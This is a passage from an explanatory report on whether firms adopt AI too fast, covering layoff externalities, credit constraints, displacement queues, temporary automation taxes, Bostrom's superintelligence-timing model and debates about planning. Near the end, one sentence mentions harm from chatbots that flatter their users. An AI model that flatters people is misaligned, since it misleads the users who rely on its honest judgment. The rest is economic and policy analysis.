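The assumption about new work matters most, because it can reverse the result. If displaced workers soon earned as much as before, l would be zero and the gap would disappear. If they ended up earning 20% more, firms would automate 72% when the joint optimum was 80%, so adoption would be too slow. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because workers displaced in the past suffered large, lasting earnings losses, though they accept that building data centres creates some better-paid jobs.

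The lost demand may also be no loss to society. In the basic model, the firms make and sell as much after the layoffs as before, but at lower prices, so their customers gain in cheaper goods what the firms lose in revenue. The firms' joint optimum is then a poor guide to what is best for everyone, since any group of sellers would like higher prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that a loss passed on only through prices needs no corrective tax.

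Their answer depends on interest rates and credit. Automation moves income from workers to owners, who save more of it. Normally interest rates would fall until someone else borrowed and spent the extra savings. But if rates are already near zero, or the displaced workers can't borrow, the economy produces less than it could. This part of the argument lies outside their model, which covers a single period and has no interest rate.

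Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model the whole economy. If the central bank and the government don't react, automation can cause a slump in which productivity rises while output and employment fall. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same technology causes a boom, and workers eventually consume more even though their share of income is smaller. The central bank may struggle to do this. Early on, keeping people employed requires lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut pay in cash terms, prices have to rise. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies, which make workers cheaper to employ and support their income. They say they are not predicting a slump.

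The early evidence can be interpreted in more than one way. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that business investment overtook consumer spending as the main contributor to US growth in early 2026. The economist Brian Albrecht sees heavy spending on data centres as evidence against a collapse in demand, because it puts savings to use. His *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to a popular essay about a downward spiral, argues that falling prices would naturally restrain such a spiral.

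Any loss of demand is probably still small. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years. If the affected workers recovered 30% of their lost income, total wages would fall by about 0.5%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary swings in spending. For now, the demand argument is a better reason to prepare employment subsidies and interest rate cuts than to tax automation. That would change if layoffs became much larger while interest rates were already near zero.

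### Workers who cannot borrow

Displaced workers often earn little for a few years and then recover part of their income. If they could borrow against those later earnings, they could get through the bad years without cutting their spending too sharply, but banks rarely lend to people who have just lost a job. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) showed in *Inefficient Automation* that this lack of credit is enough to make automation too fast, even with a single firm and no lost sales.

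A firm weighs present against future profits at the market interest rate. A worker who has run out of savings values a dollar today far more than that rate implies. The firm therefore automates early and pushes wages down just when the affected workers most need the money. Slower automation moves some of their income from later years to the years when they are short of money. A government would want this even if it did not care about equality.

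Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the US economy, including how wages in different occupations have changed since 1980. Without intervention, half of the eventual automation takes 16 years. Under the best policy they found, it takes 22. A tax on automation of about 5% produces this slowdown, rising to 7% over the first decade and falling to roughly zero by year 25.

The overall gain is modest, equivalent to 0.20% more consumption. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. A 2022 working paper by Beraja and Zorzi estimated the overall gain at 4%, twenty times as much, so the direction of the result is far more certain than its size. If the gain is 0.20%, a deployment plan that cost more than that share of consumption to run would fail the test for avoidable disruption.

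Giving the workers money would also help them, and in principle a government could remove the problem by replacing the credit they can't get. A government willing to pay would have much less reason to slow firms down. But Beraja and Zorzi calculated that matching the benefit of the tax would take about $20,000 for the average automated worker. The total would far exceed US budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign competition.

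This is the best-supported reason for slower adoption, since economists have often observed both lasting losses of earnings and limited credit. But the calibration is based on decades of gradual automation. If AI displaced people within a few years, more of them would need credit at the same time, and slowing adoption might be worth more than 0.20%.

The effects of automation also depend on who owns the machines. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compared long-run outcomes for households that can't fully insure themselves. Automation lowered consumption when a few people owned the machines and retraining worked badly, and raised it when ownership was broad and the technology was much more productive. Using US data on AI adoption, share ownership and spending habits, Bayraktar placed the current economy close to the boundary between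 these two outcomes.

### Self-fulfilling automation

Firms may also automate because they expect other firms to. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a region of service businesses, such as law practices and design studios, that all already use AI. Each firm can either keep a team of specialists working with the AI or replace much of the team with AI that it pays for by use. Keeping the team lets the firm charge more, but it must pay salaries even when business is bad.

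Suppose replacing part of a firm's team with AI would save $190,000 a year, but the firm would keep 20 cents less of each dollar of sales, before paying salaries. If every firm keeps its full team, the staff spend their wages locally and each firm sells $1 million a year. Replacing staff would then lose a firm $200,000 to save $190,000, so it keeps them. If every firm automates, sales fall to $900,000 and the loss is only $180,000, so each firm replaces staff. Either outcome can last, even though the firms and the technology are the same in both. Every firm earns more when all of them keep their teams, but once all have automated, a firm that rebuilt its team alone would earn less.

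Unlike in the Layoff Trap model, a firm's best choice here depends on what its rivals do, so expectations can decide the outcome. Starting from the same number of surviving teams, firms rebuild if they expect the local market to grow and automate if they expect it to shrink.

Banerjee and Wang also propose a different remedy, in which firms that have automated pay those that keep teams. The payments add up to zero, so the government spends nothing, and they end once the teams are back because the larger market then supports those teams. Regulators in California and China already run similar schemes, in which carmakers that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more. If too few teams survive, however, rebuilding costs more than it brings in, and the best policy is to let automation continue. This is a reason to act early if the region is in such a trap.

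That condition is hard to meet. In the example, with fixed wages and owners who live elsewhere, two outcomes are possible only if the salaries saved are between about $181,000 and $200,000. Below that range, every firm keeps its team whatever the others do, and above it every firm automates. More flexible wages narrow the range. Local ownership can widen it, because the fees for AI still leave the region.

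The leak is also more plausible for a town than for the US as a whole, since fees that leave Ohio may be spent in California. A country that buys all its AI from abroad is closer to the region in Banerjee and Wang's model. The model is a useful warning about self-fulfilling pessimism, but policymakers would need evidence from real local markets to justify making some firms pay others.

### The case that adoption is too slow

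Most firms have access to AI but have not reorganised their work around it. Firms give workers AI tools much faster than they redesign jobs to use them, and Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a trading firm, argue that productivity depends on the speed of the redesign. Electricity could power factories in 1882, but the productivity gains took decades to appear because owners first had to rebuild their factories around electric motors.

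Slow reorganisation doesn't prove that adoption is too slow. If redesigning a claims department costs an insurer more than it saves, the insurer is right to wait. Adoption is too slow only if some of the benefits of a firm's adoption go to others. An insurer that spends two years finding out which tasks AI can handle pays for every failed trial. Its competitors can then copy what worked or hire the staff who learned how to do it, so each insurer has a reason to let another go first.

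It is easy to add this to the Layoff Trap model. Let b be the benefit that each automated task brings to people outside the firm. The joint optimum becomes (s − l + b)/k, and firms adopt too slowly if

b > l(1 − 1/N).

In the example, b would have to exceed 0.28, or 28% of the wage for the task. That is high for a routine use that every firm has already worked out, but quite possible for the first hospital or bank that redesigns a whole department. Adoption may therefore be too slow among pioneers and too fast among the firms that follow. If so, a planner could subsidise experiments whose results are public while taxing or phasing in the routine replacement of staff.

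Verschuere and Cameron, whose employer may hold shares in AI companies for itself, expect AI to add about $2 trillion to US output in the long run and to eliminate around 20 million jobs. They think rigid labour markets and weak competition are more dangerous than fast adoption. Their optimism depends on displaced workers finding well-paid work. If those workers don't, Verschuere and Cameron expect a lasting gap in demand that interest rate cuts can't close. They are more pessimistic about monetary policy than Fornaro and Wolf.

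### Data that would settle the question

The rate of adoption can't show whether firms are adopting AI too fast, since the quarter of US businesses that use it could be too many or too few. The most useful figure would be what displaced workers earn several years later, compared with similar workers whose employers did not adopt AI. Earnings that stayed well below the old wage would support the case for slowing down, while earnings above it would support the case against. Researchers would also have to follow young people who were never hired, because employers have mostly cut hiring rather than laying workers off, and counts of layoffs miss these people.

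Researchers could test the demand argument directly by comparing other firms' sales in towns where a large employer replaced staff with AI to those in similar towns where none did. They would need to measure prices and quantities separately. If shops sold as much as before at lower prices, their customers gained what the shops lost. If shops sold less and laid off staff, the loss was real rather than a transfer to customers. Researchers could test for shared benefits by checking whether later adopters reorganise faster and more cheaply after a competitor has shown how.

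Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking at profits. Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so a fall in profits during mass layoffs would be hard to explain without lost demand. The evidence so far suggests that profits are rising instead, since Verschuere and Cameron find that the gains are going to the companies that sell AI and the firms that buy it. But rising profits don't rule out excessive automation, because each firm in the five-firm example automates far too much and still earns slightly more than it did before anyone automated.

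Share ownership provides another test of the Layoff Trap model, which implies that competing firms should automate less when the same investors own them, because those investors bear more of the lost sales. *From Shares to Machines* (Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues, 2026) used mergers between large investors in the US to study this and found that common ownership drives automation. The paper's explanation is that firms with the same owners avoid bidding up each other's wages and use machines instead. The lost-demand effect may still exist, but in the paper's data it doesn't seem to outweigh the effect on wages.

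### Rivalry between states and other omissions

These models leave out several costs that could make adoption too fast even if nobody lost a job, including crowding in retraining programmes and the lost chance to learn about a sector's risks before AI spreads through it. Gans (2026) describes another in *Replaceable but Employed*. When a developer publicly demonstrates a machine, human work can feel less meaningful, which increases demand for the machine. Developing it can then be profitable for the company but harmful to society, even while people keep their jobs.

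Rivalry between states is a larger omission. A government that hurries AI into its army or industries gets most of the advantage, while other countries bear part of the risk. Governments could therefore move too fast for much the same reason as the five firms, and no higher authority can tax them to correct it. Rivalry also gives a country more to lose by slowing down alone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that an automation tax in one country could push adoption abroad, and they suggest joint action or border charges like those some governments use for carbon. Such charges might protect a manufacturer from untaxed competitors, but they would do little to reassure a government that fears falling behind militarily.

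## Setting the pace: what speed and delay cost

The same number of layoffs does more harm when they come close together, because trainers and employers can take on only so many people a year. Levy Yeyati (2026) works out how much harm this crowding does in *Too fast to adjust*. Firms eventually automate the same amount of work in every scenario and only the speed changes, so the results show the effect of pace alone.

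### Two speeds for the same automation

Levy Yeyati assumes that AI will eventually automate 35% of the work people do, and that firms have already made a tenth of that change. Let a be the share of the change that firms have made and κ the speed at which it spreads. Each year a rises by

κ × a × (1 − a).

Adoption is slow at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again as firms run out of work to automate. Going from 10% to 90% adoption takes 4.39/κ years. Levy Yeyati compares κ = 0.30, which gives 14.6 years, with κ = 1, which gives 4.4.

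The share of the workforce that loses its job each year is

0.35 × κ × a × (1 − a).

This peaks at 0.35 × κ/4, when firms are halfway through the change.

People who lose their jobs join a queue for retraining and new work. If U is the number in the queue and Z is adjustment capacity, the number who return to work each year is

Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z)).

When the queue is short, this number is close to 1.26 × U, so the average worker is back in a job within ten months. Levy Yeyati took the 1.26 rate from US federal training records. When the queue is long, the number approaches its limit, Z, and each new arrival only lengthens the wait. If capacity is 2.6% of the workforce a year, the average wait is about one year with 1% of the workforce in the queue, about two years with 5%, and almost four with 10%.

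Some people in the queue give up. From time to time they get a chance to leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early, and they take it if

d ≥ V,

where d is what leaving is worth to them and V is what they expect from staying. If such chances come up at a rate χ, people leave the queue at a rate of χ × P(d ≥ V). A long queue lowers V because a new job is further away. A rush of retrained workers into the same occupations lowers V again by pushing down wages there.

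| | Slower path | Faster path |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Time until displacement peaks | 7.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Peak displacement, share of workforce a year | 2.6% | 8.75% |
| Total displaced, share of workforce | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Displaced workers who leave for good | 8% | 26% |

The 18-point gap in the last row applies to the 31.5% of workers who lose their jobs. The faster path therefore pushes another 0.18 × 0.315 ≈ 5.7% of all workers out of the labour force. In a country with 100 million workers, that is 5.7 million people, even though firms automate the same jobs on both paths.

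The 8% is an input that Levy Yeyati took from a January 2024 survey of 1,425 displaced Americans, adjusting the model until the slower path reproduced it. The survey recorded people's status at a single moment, so some of those who had apparently left the workforce may have gone back to work later. The 26% also depends on capacity, which nobody has measured. Levy Yeyati's central scenario sets it equal to peak displacement on the slower path, 2.6% of the workforce a year. With half that capacity, 24% of displaced workers would leave on the slower path and 45% on the faster one. The direction of the result is convincing, but the exact numbers are illustrative.

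Neither path is a forecast. Even the slower one begins by displacing almost 1% of workers a year, far more than the 0.7% over three years that executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect. If the executives are right, the queue will stay short for now, and a government has some time to prepare.

### The productivity gain that would justify speed

The faster path also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Let g be the lasting rise in labour productivity from full adoption, after subtracting what the technology costs. With Levy Yeyati's formula and discount rate of 4%, getting that rise on the faster path is worth about 7.5 × g years of average earnings for each member of the workforce. The two paths break even when

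g = extra losses on the faster path / 7.5.

The losses come from time spent in the queue and from people who leave for good. If a planner cares only about market output, everything the leavers would have earned counts as lost. The extra losses then equal about 0.9 years of average earnings per member of the workforce, and the faster path needs a 12.0% productivity gain to break even.

Levy Yeyati's welfare measure also counts the value of time outside work. In an experiment by the economists Mas and Pallais, job applicants valued that time at 58% of what they could have earned, so the measure counts only 42% of the leavers' lost earnings as a loss. This lowers the break-even gain to 7.2%. Time in the queue isn't treated as leisure, so it accounts for 3.8 points of both thresholds.

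The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published a range of estimates of how much AI will add to productivity growth. Compounded over ten years, the high estimate gives a gain of 9.4%, which is enough for the faster path to pass the welfare test but not the output test. The faster path fails both tests with the low estimate, 4.1%, and with a gain of 1.4% based on the hours workers report saving. None of these figures exactly measures the net gain still to come, which is the model's input.

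The choice of pace therefore depends partly on how much people who wanted to keep working value a life without work. The applicants in the experiment were choosing between job offers, and a 50-year-old who gives up after two years in a queue may value the free time much less than they did. If leavers value it at only 30% of their lost earnings, the welfare threshold rises to 9.5% and even the OECD's high case narrowly fails to meet it. If they value it at 72%, the threshold falls to 6.1%.

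The eventual amount of automation matters even more. If AI automates 25% of work instead of 35%, the welfare threshold drops to 3.8%, and at 45% it rises to 9.9%. But automating more work would probably also bring a larger productivity gain, so a high threshold isn't by itself a reason to slow down.

Doubling training capacity cuts the welfare threshold from 7.2% to 3.4%, and halving it raises the threshold to 9.0%. With only a sixth of the central capacity, however, the threshold falls back to 7.6%, because so many people leave on the slower path that speeding up drives out fewer additional people. This drop is not a reason to neglect training.

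Levy Yeyati's model leaves out two things that probably affect the result in opposite directions. It gives no extra weight to the losses of displaced workers, who are likely to be worse off than the people who gain. Adding that weight would strengthen the case for the slower path. The model also leaves out any productivity gains from AI in the jobs that displaced workers move into. With those gains, the jobs would pay more, fewer people would give up, and the faster path would look better.

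### Slowing adoption or building capacity

Each person who joins a crowded queue makes everyone else wait longer. At the peak of the slower path, one more displaced worker causes a loss equivalent to 2.51 years of average earnings. The worker bears 1.22 years of it, and others in the queue bear the remaining 1.29. Employers have no reason to take the loss to others in the queue into account.

By Levy Yeyati's figures, a firm that fully compensates the worker it displaces will still automate the job at the peak instead of waiting five years if doing so earns it more than 0.46 years of average earnings. Society benefits on net only if the firm earns more than 1.29 years of average earnings. If the gain falls between the two, the firm automates too early, and severance pay doesn't correct this because it goes only to the firm's own worker.

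A planner can reduce crowding by delaying displacement or by enlarging capacity. Displacing the same worker five years after the peak lowers the cost to others from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.46. Doubling capacity instead lowers it to 0.31 and lets the firm automate on time. Halving capacity raises it to 1.85.

This comparison favors capacity because it leaves out the cost of doubling it, which Levy Yeyati doesn't give. The thresholds do imply a rough value, though. On the faster path, doubling capacity saves at least 0.29 years of average earnings for each member of the workforce. Divided among only the people who lose their jobs, that is about 0.9 years each, or roughly $67,000 at the US earnings used in the paper. If a government could double capacity for less than that per displaced worker, it should do so before it considers slowing adoption.

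A government may not be able to expand retraining capacity enough, because capacity includes employers with jobs to fill as well as instructors and classrooms, and a government can't simply buy more of those. The main US federal training programme trained 37,119 laid-off workers in its 2024 programme year, while the central scenario of 2.6% of the workforce would mean about 4.5 million Americans a year. The two numbers measure different things, since most laid-off workers find jobs without a federal programme. But even a tenfold expansion of the programme would train fewer than a tenth as many people as the scenario involves, leaving aside how well the retraining works.

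The timing of added capacity matters at least as much as its size. If capacity grows by 5% a year from the start of the transition, the welfare threshold falls only from 7.2% to 6.5%. Displacement peaks after 2.2 years on the faster path, when that growth has added only 12% to capacity, and after 7.3 years on the slower path, when it has added 44%. Slowing adoption therefore makes much more sense if the extra time is used to build capacity.

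### A tax that fades away

If a government does want to slow adoption, it could use a temporary tax. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, calculated how high the tax should be and how quickly it should end. In their model, workers in some occupations compete directly with a machine, so their wage can't stay above what the machine costs. If A is the machine's productivity and τ is the tax rate, the wage is

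(1 + τ) / A.

Wages in these occupations fall as A rises, and a tax slows the fall. Meanwhile, workers gradually move to other occupations, where wages are rising.

The best tax rate is higher when many workers are still in the affected jobs, when they need an extra dollar much more than other people do, and when the machines push their wages down sharply. It falls to zero as workers leave those jobs. A small tax helps at the start because it raises pay for people whose income is dropping and does very little damage, since it deters only the uses of the machines that were barely worth the money.

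Slowing technical progress itself is a worse way to protect these workers. It makes even the most valuable uses more expensive and raises no revenue to share. Lehr and Restrepo estimated that if the technology that automated routine American jobs had advanced half as fast, welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even with no tax in place. This is a good reason to slow the use of AI rather than its invention when the worry is about jobs, but the estimate doesn't cover accidents or misuse.

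For those routine jobs, which include clerical, sales, factory and transport work, the paper's introduction puts the best tax at 7.5% to 10% in the decade from 1985. The detailed results range from 7% to 16%, depending on how well workers can borrow and share risks. In the most cautious case, the tax starts at 7% and falls to 2.5% by 2010. Without the tax, automation left workers in the affected jobs worse off by the equivalent of 1% to 3% of their consumption, while everyone else gained 8%. The tax improves the affected workers' position by 2 to 4 points and lowers everyone else's by 1 to 2.

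When workers can save and borrow, the best policy holds automation back almost completely for the first four or five years. Lehr and Restrepo compare this to announcing a technology well in advance and then introducing it gradually. Workers use the time to save and look for other jobs. A credible timetable could therefore partly replace a tax, though Lehr and Restrepo did not test an announcement without a delay.

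The case for the tax depends on several conditions:

- **Workers move slowly.** Routine workers left the affected jobs at a rate of only 2.7% a year. In a similar calculation for Colombia, which slashed its import tariffs between 1990 and 1992, Lehr and Restrepo found that workers would have had to move at about 20% a year to justify such speed. The actual rate was about 3%.
- **The government can't identify the losers.** If it could pay exactly the people whom automation harmed, it would have no reason to tax the machines. General benefits are a poor substitute, because most of the money goes to people whom automation hasn't harmed.
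- **Workers have little savings or credit.** The tax can be lower and end sooner if they can borrow against future earnings. Beraja and Zorzi's tax of about 5%, which corrects for scarce credit alone, is of a similar size.
- **The tax doesn't trap people.** Higher pay in a declining occupation is a reason to stay in it. If workers respond strongly to this, the tax should end sooner, and a later subsidy for automation may even be worthwhile.

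Taxing AI in this way would be difficult. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists recent American proposals, including a fixed charge on each token (the small unit of text by which AI companies meter use), a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, and a 3% levy on revenue from AI models. Critics of the fixed charge point out that companies decide what counts as a token. They also say that token prices have fallen about two-hundred-fold a year, so a charge that is modest today could soon be many times the price. A percentage surcharge avoids both problems, but customers could still switch to foreign suppliers.

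None of these taxes distinguishes between an insurer that replaces its clerks and a hospital that uses the same model to catch more tumours. Lehr and Restrepo's tax, by contrast, applies only to technology that replaces workers, and it varies by occupation. A flat 10% tax on all AI use would also slow uses that displace nobody, even though it may look like their result.

A temporary tax must also end. Colombia's government cut tariffs quickly, in part because it feared its successors would abandon a gradual reform. A government that taxes AI has the opposite problem because it may come to rely on the revenue. Writing the declining rates into the original law would help, as would a trigger that ends the tax early if displaced workers find good jobs quickly.

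### What delay costs

The slower path reaches the halfway point of adoption about five years after the faster one. If the OECD's high case is right, the output lost in the meantime is worth about 0.7 years of average earnings for each member of the workforce, or about $52,000 at US earnings. In the low case it is about 0.3 years. These are large losses, and some of the people who would bear them are poor, so a planner who counts only the layoffs avoided will slow down too much.

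Delay may also cost lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose AI leads to treatments that would prevent 1% of those deaths. If slower deployment delayed the treatments by a year, about 620,000 more people would die. Levy Yeyati's thresholds leave out losses of this kind.

Nobody knows the true percentage, and it depends on what a plan slows down. A tax on replacing clerks with AI needn't delay a cancer drug. Clinical trials also limit how quickly a discovery reaches patients. If trials are the bottleneck and promising drugs are already waiting to be tested, finding more candidates a year earlier saves few lives until someone expands the trials. But if discovery is the bottleneck, patients wait an extra year for treatment for each year that discovery is delayed.

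### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has applied the argument about lives to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In the simplest calculation, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching it immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives people a longer expected life if

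(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds as long as x is below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a dangerous operation.

How long to wait while researchers make the launch safer depends on the initial risk and how quickly it falls. In the model, one person in 40 dies each year, so waiting a year reduces the chance of success by about 2.5%. Waiting is worthwhile only while safety research reduces the risk by more than that. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of research removes about 2 percentage points of risk, but deaths during that year reduce the chance of success by about as much, so the best wait is only eight months. If the risk is 5%, the same rate of progress doesn't justify waiting at all. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the best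 wait is 3.9 years.

Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an early launch, because the safety work is either finished soon or advances too slowly to justify waiting.

Some of the results depend heavily on the assumptions. In Bostrom's basic model, an immediate launch is best if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. If people value future years 3% less for each year they have to wait, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, an immediate launch is best again. The 97% limit also assumes that any launch that doesn't kill everyone is certain to cure ageing. If the chance of a cure were 1%, and people otherwise lived as long as they do now, the limit would drop to about 25%.

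Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours building it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The length of the pause would depend partly on the results of tests run during it, which is better than fixing a date in advance.

But developers would have to stop just when competition gave them the strongest reason to continue. Bostrom puts the leading developer's lead at a few months at most, while several of his scenarios call for a pause of more than a year, which would need an agreement among rivals. He also warns that pauses can backfire. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones, and an exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes. If computing power and methods keep improving during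 a pause, its end could bring a sudden jump in capabilities that is more dangerous than steady progress.

Most replies object to what the calculation leaves out. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that it counts only people alive today and measures only their own well-being, although many people care about future generations. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom doesn't discuss. Jan Kulveit, who has also warned of gradual disempowerment, commented on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people also want the world to continue and want to live in one they understand. Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

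Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider this viewpoint the whole truth and was working out one part of a more complicated moral view. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist. That fairly describes most budgets, but it doesn't show that voters would accept a high risk of extinction in exchange for longer lives.

Counting future people greatly changes the answer. In 2003 Bostrom himself showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make humanity more likely to survive. Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* treats a risk of a few per cent, far below 97%, as a gamble humanity might rationally take. It also warns that people who care only about their own survival have reason to accept more risk.

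Bostrom's figures are therefore a poor guide to how much risk a government should accept. His method is more useful, because it requires anyone who proposes a delay to say what will improve during it and how fast. But the method has little bearing on the pace of ordinary office automation, which is unlikely to cause human extinction or cure ageing.

### Figures to estimate before choosing a pace

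A planner needs at least these estimates, each with a range:

1. **The share of work that AI will eventually displace.** Levy Yeyati's welfare threshold is very sensitive to this figure.
2. **Displacement per year at the peak, and the date of the peak.** Executives' expectations give a starting point, but the estimate should also include young people who were never hired.
3. **Adjustment capacity.** The planner needs to know how many people return to work each year now, and how much longer it takes them when the queue grows.
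4. **The cost and speed of adding capacity.** If a government can double it in two years, it has much less reason to slow adoption than if doubling takes ten.
5. **The share of displaced workers who never return, and what their time is worth to them.** A survey that followed the same people for several years would improve on the 8% benchmark.
6. **The net productivity gain still to come.** Current estimates lie on both sides of the welfare threshold.
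7. **The lives and health lost per year of delay.** These need a separate estimate for each use of AI, since one number for the whole economy would treat a diagnostic tool like a billing system.
8. **How quickly waiting reduces the danger.** This applies to safety research as much as to training.
9. **How much activity would move abroad under each tax or rule the planner is considering.**

Adjustment capacity is the best place to start, because it has a large effect on the result and governments already hold much of the data. Large factory and office closures leave hundreds of people looking for work in the same area at once. Governments could compare how long these people take to find work with how long similar workers take in quieter years, which would show how quickly crowding sets in. They could do this now, before AI has displaced many people.

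## Deciding how much to plan, with evidence from earlier transitions

Even with good estimates of displacement and training capacity, a government must decide how much to settle in advance. Retraining illustrates the three main options. Under a detailed plan, officials decide now which occupations will shrink in which year and reserve courses for their workers. Under a few rules with triggers, the legislature funds a basic service now and passes a law that, for example, doubles training places in any region where displaced workers wait more than nine months for a job. Under the third option, adapting as problems appear, the government waits for the layoffs and then works out what to do.

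A detailed plan gives people the most notice, but it depends on accurate forecasts. Adapting as problems appear requires no forecast, but help that takes years to build will arrive late. A trigger requires the government to foresee what kind of trouble may come, though not when or where, and it fails if officials measure the wrong thing.

### Knowledge that no planner holds

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case against detailed planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He pointed out that everyone plans, so the dispute is over whether one authority should direct the whole economy under a single plan (central planning) or many people should make separate plans (competition). He thought the better system was the one that made fuller use of what people already know.

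Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is standing idle or which employee could do a harder job. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and people can't pass it on to a ministry as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in ways that matter. He concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without having to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

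Recent data on AI support Hayek. Researchers often score occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and a planner might use these scores to schedule its deployment. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) compares such scores with what nearly 14,000 American workers reported doing. Some of the scores explain about half of the variation in use between occupations, but they can be badly wrong about particular jobs. They imply that 61% of medical secretaries use AI, but only 16.8% do. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use it, roughly double the prediction. The scores also poorly predict which workers within an occupation will use AI.

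A timetable for each industry's adoption of AI would therefore probably be a bad one. But a government needs much less knowledge to influence the overall pace or prepare for the consequences. To shorten a queue for retraining, officials need to know how many people are waiting, how long they wait and how many places exist. They don't need to know which claims clerk an insurer should keep, because the insurer still makes that decision even if the government taxes automation or pays wage insurance.

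Prices also leave out some costs, such as the longer wait that each displaced worker causes for everyone else in the retraining queue. A tax can add that cost to the price of automating and leave the decision whether to automate to people who know the local circumstances. Hayek's point about statistics still applies to the choice of trigger. A national unemployment rate can stay low while one town loses its main employer, so a trigger should use local figures.

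### Effects that become clear too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described a different problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people could control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify it. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by then people and institutions have adjusted their behaviour to the technology, and groups that benefit from it resist change. For example, an insurer that has stopped training claims staff can't quickly go back to handling claims without AI.

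Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up soon and are easy and inexpensive to correct. He favoured keeping several options open and making small changes, and he distrusted projects with long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations. He also warned that a forecast can seem correct because people acted on it. Energy planners who expected demand to grow built more power stations, consumers got used to the extra supply, and demand grew. A ministry that dismisses its caseworkers because it expects AI to replace them will likewise come to depend on AI, even if the forecast was poor.

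This is a strong argument against plans that would be hard to reverse, but a much weaker one against preparation, since a government can cancel a wage insurance scheme that nobody needs. It also counts against waiting, which can leave a society with a technology it can no longer change. Triggers help with late control because a legislature can pass them before many groups have an interest in blocking them, but they don't help with harms that nobody has thought to measure.

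Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but didn't explain how to identify them or how to give them influence over more powerful groups.

### The forecast of slow diffusion

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that society faces a sudden transition. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, deciding to use them and reorganising work around them, and argue that faster invention does not remove the limits on the later stages.

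Safety is one of those limits. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could pick out patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Each organisation also has to learn how to use AI through trial and error, because much of what it knows is unwritten.

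Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that help whatever happens, and avoid restricting freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject. They therefore favour resilience over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which would fail if somebody leaked a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

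Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), lists three signs of an extraordinary intervention: it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal process of government. An emergency decree banning new model releases would have all three, while a law that expands retraining when local job searches lengthen would have none. A tax on automation that starts when waiting times pass a fixed limit would also respond to measured harm under an ordinary law.

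Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the same essay that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it, and that defending schools, hospitals and power grids requires "investment and planning". They had already written in a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that social effects are harder to predict than technical progress. The spread of AI companions surprised most observers, as did some of the harm from chatbots that flatter their users, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. They want institutions that can react quickly to surprises, but somebody has to build that ability beforehand. They disagree much more with planners who would restrict AI developers than with those who would prepare everyone else.

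### Adoption and capability in 2026

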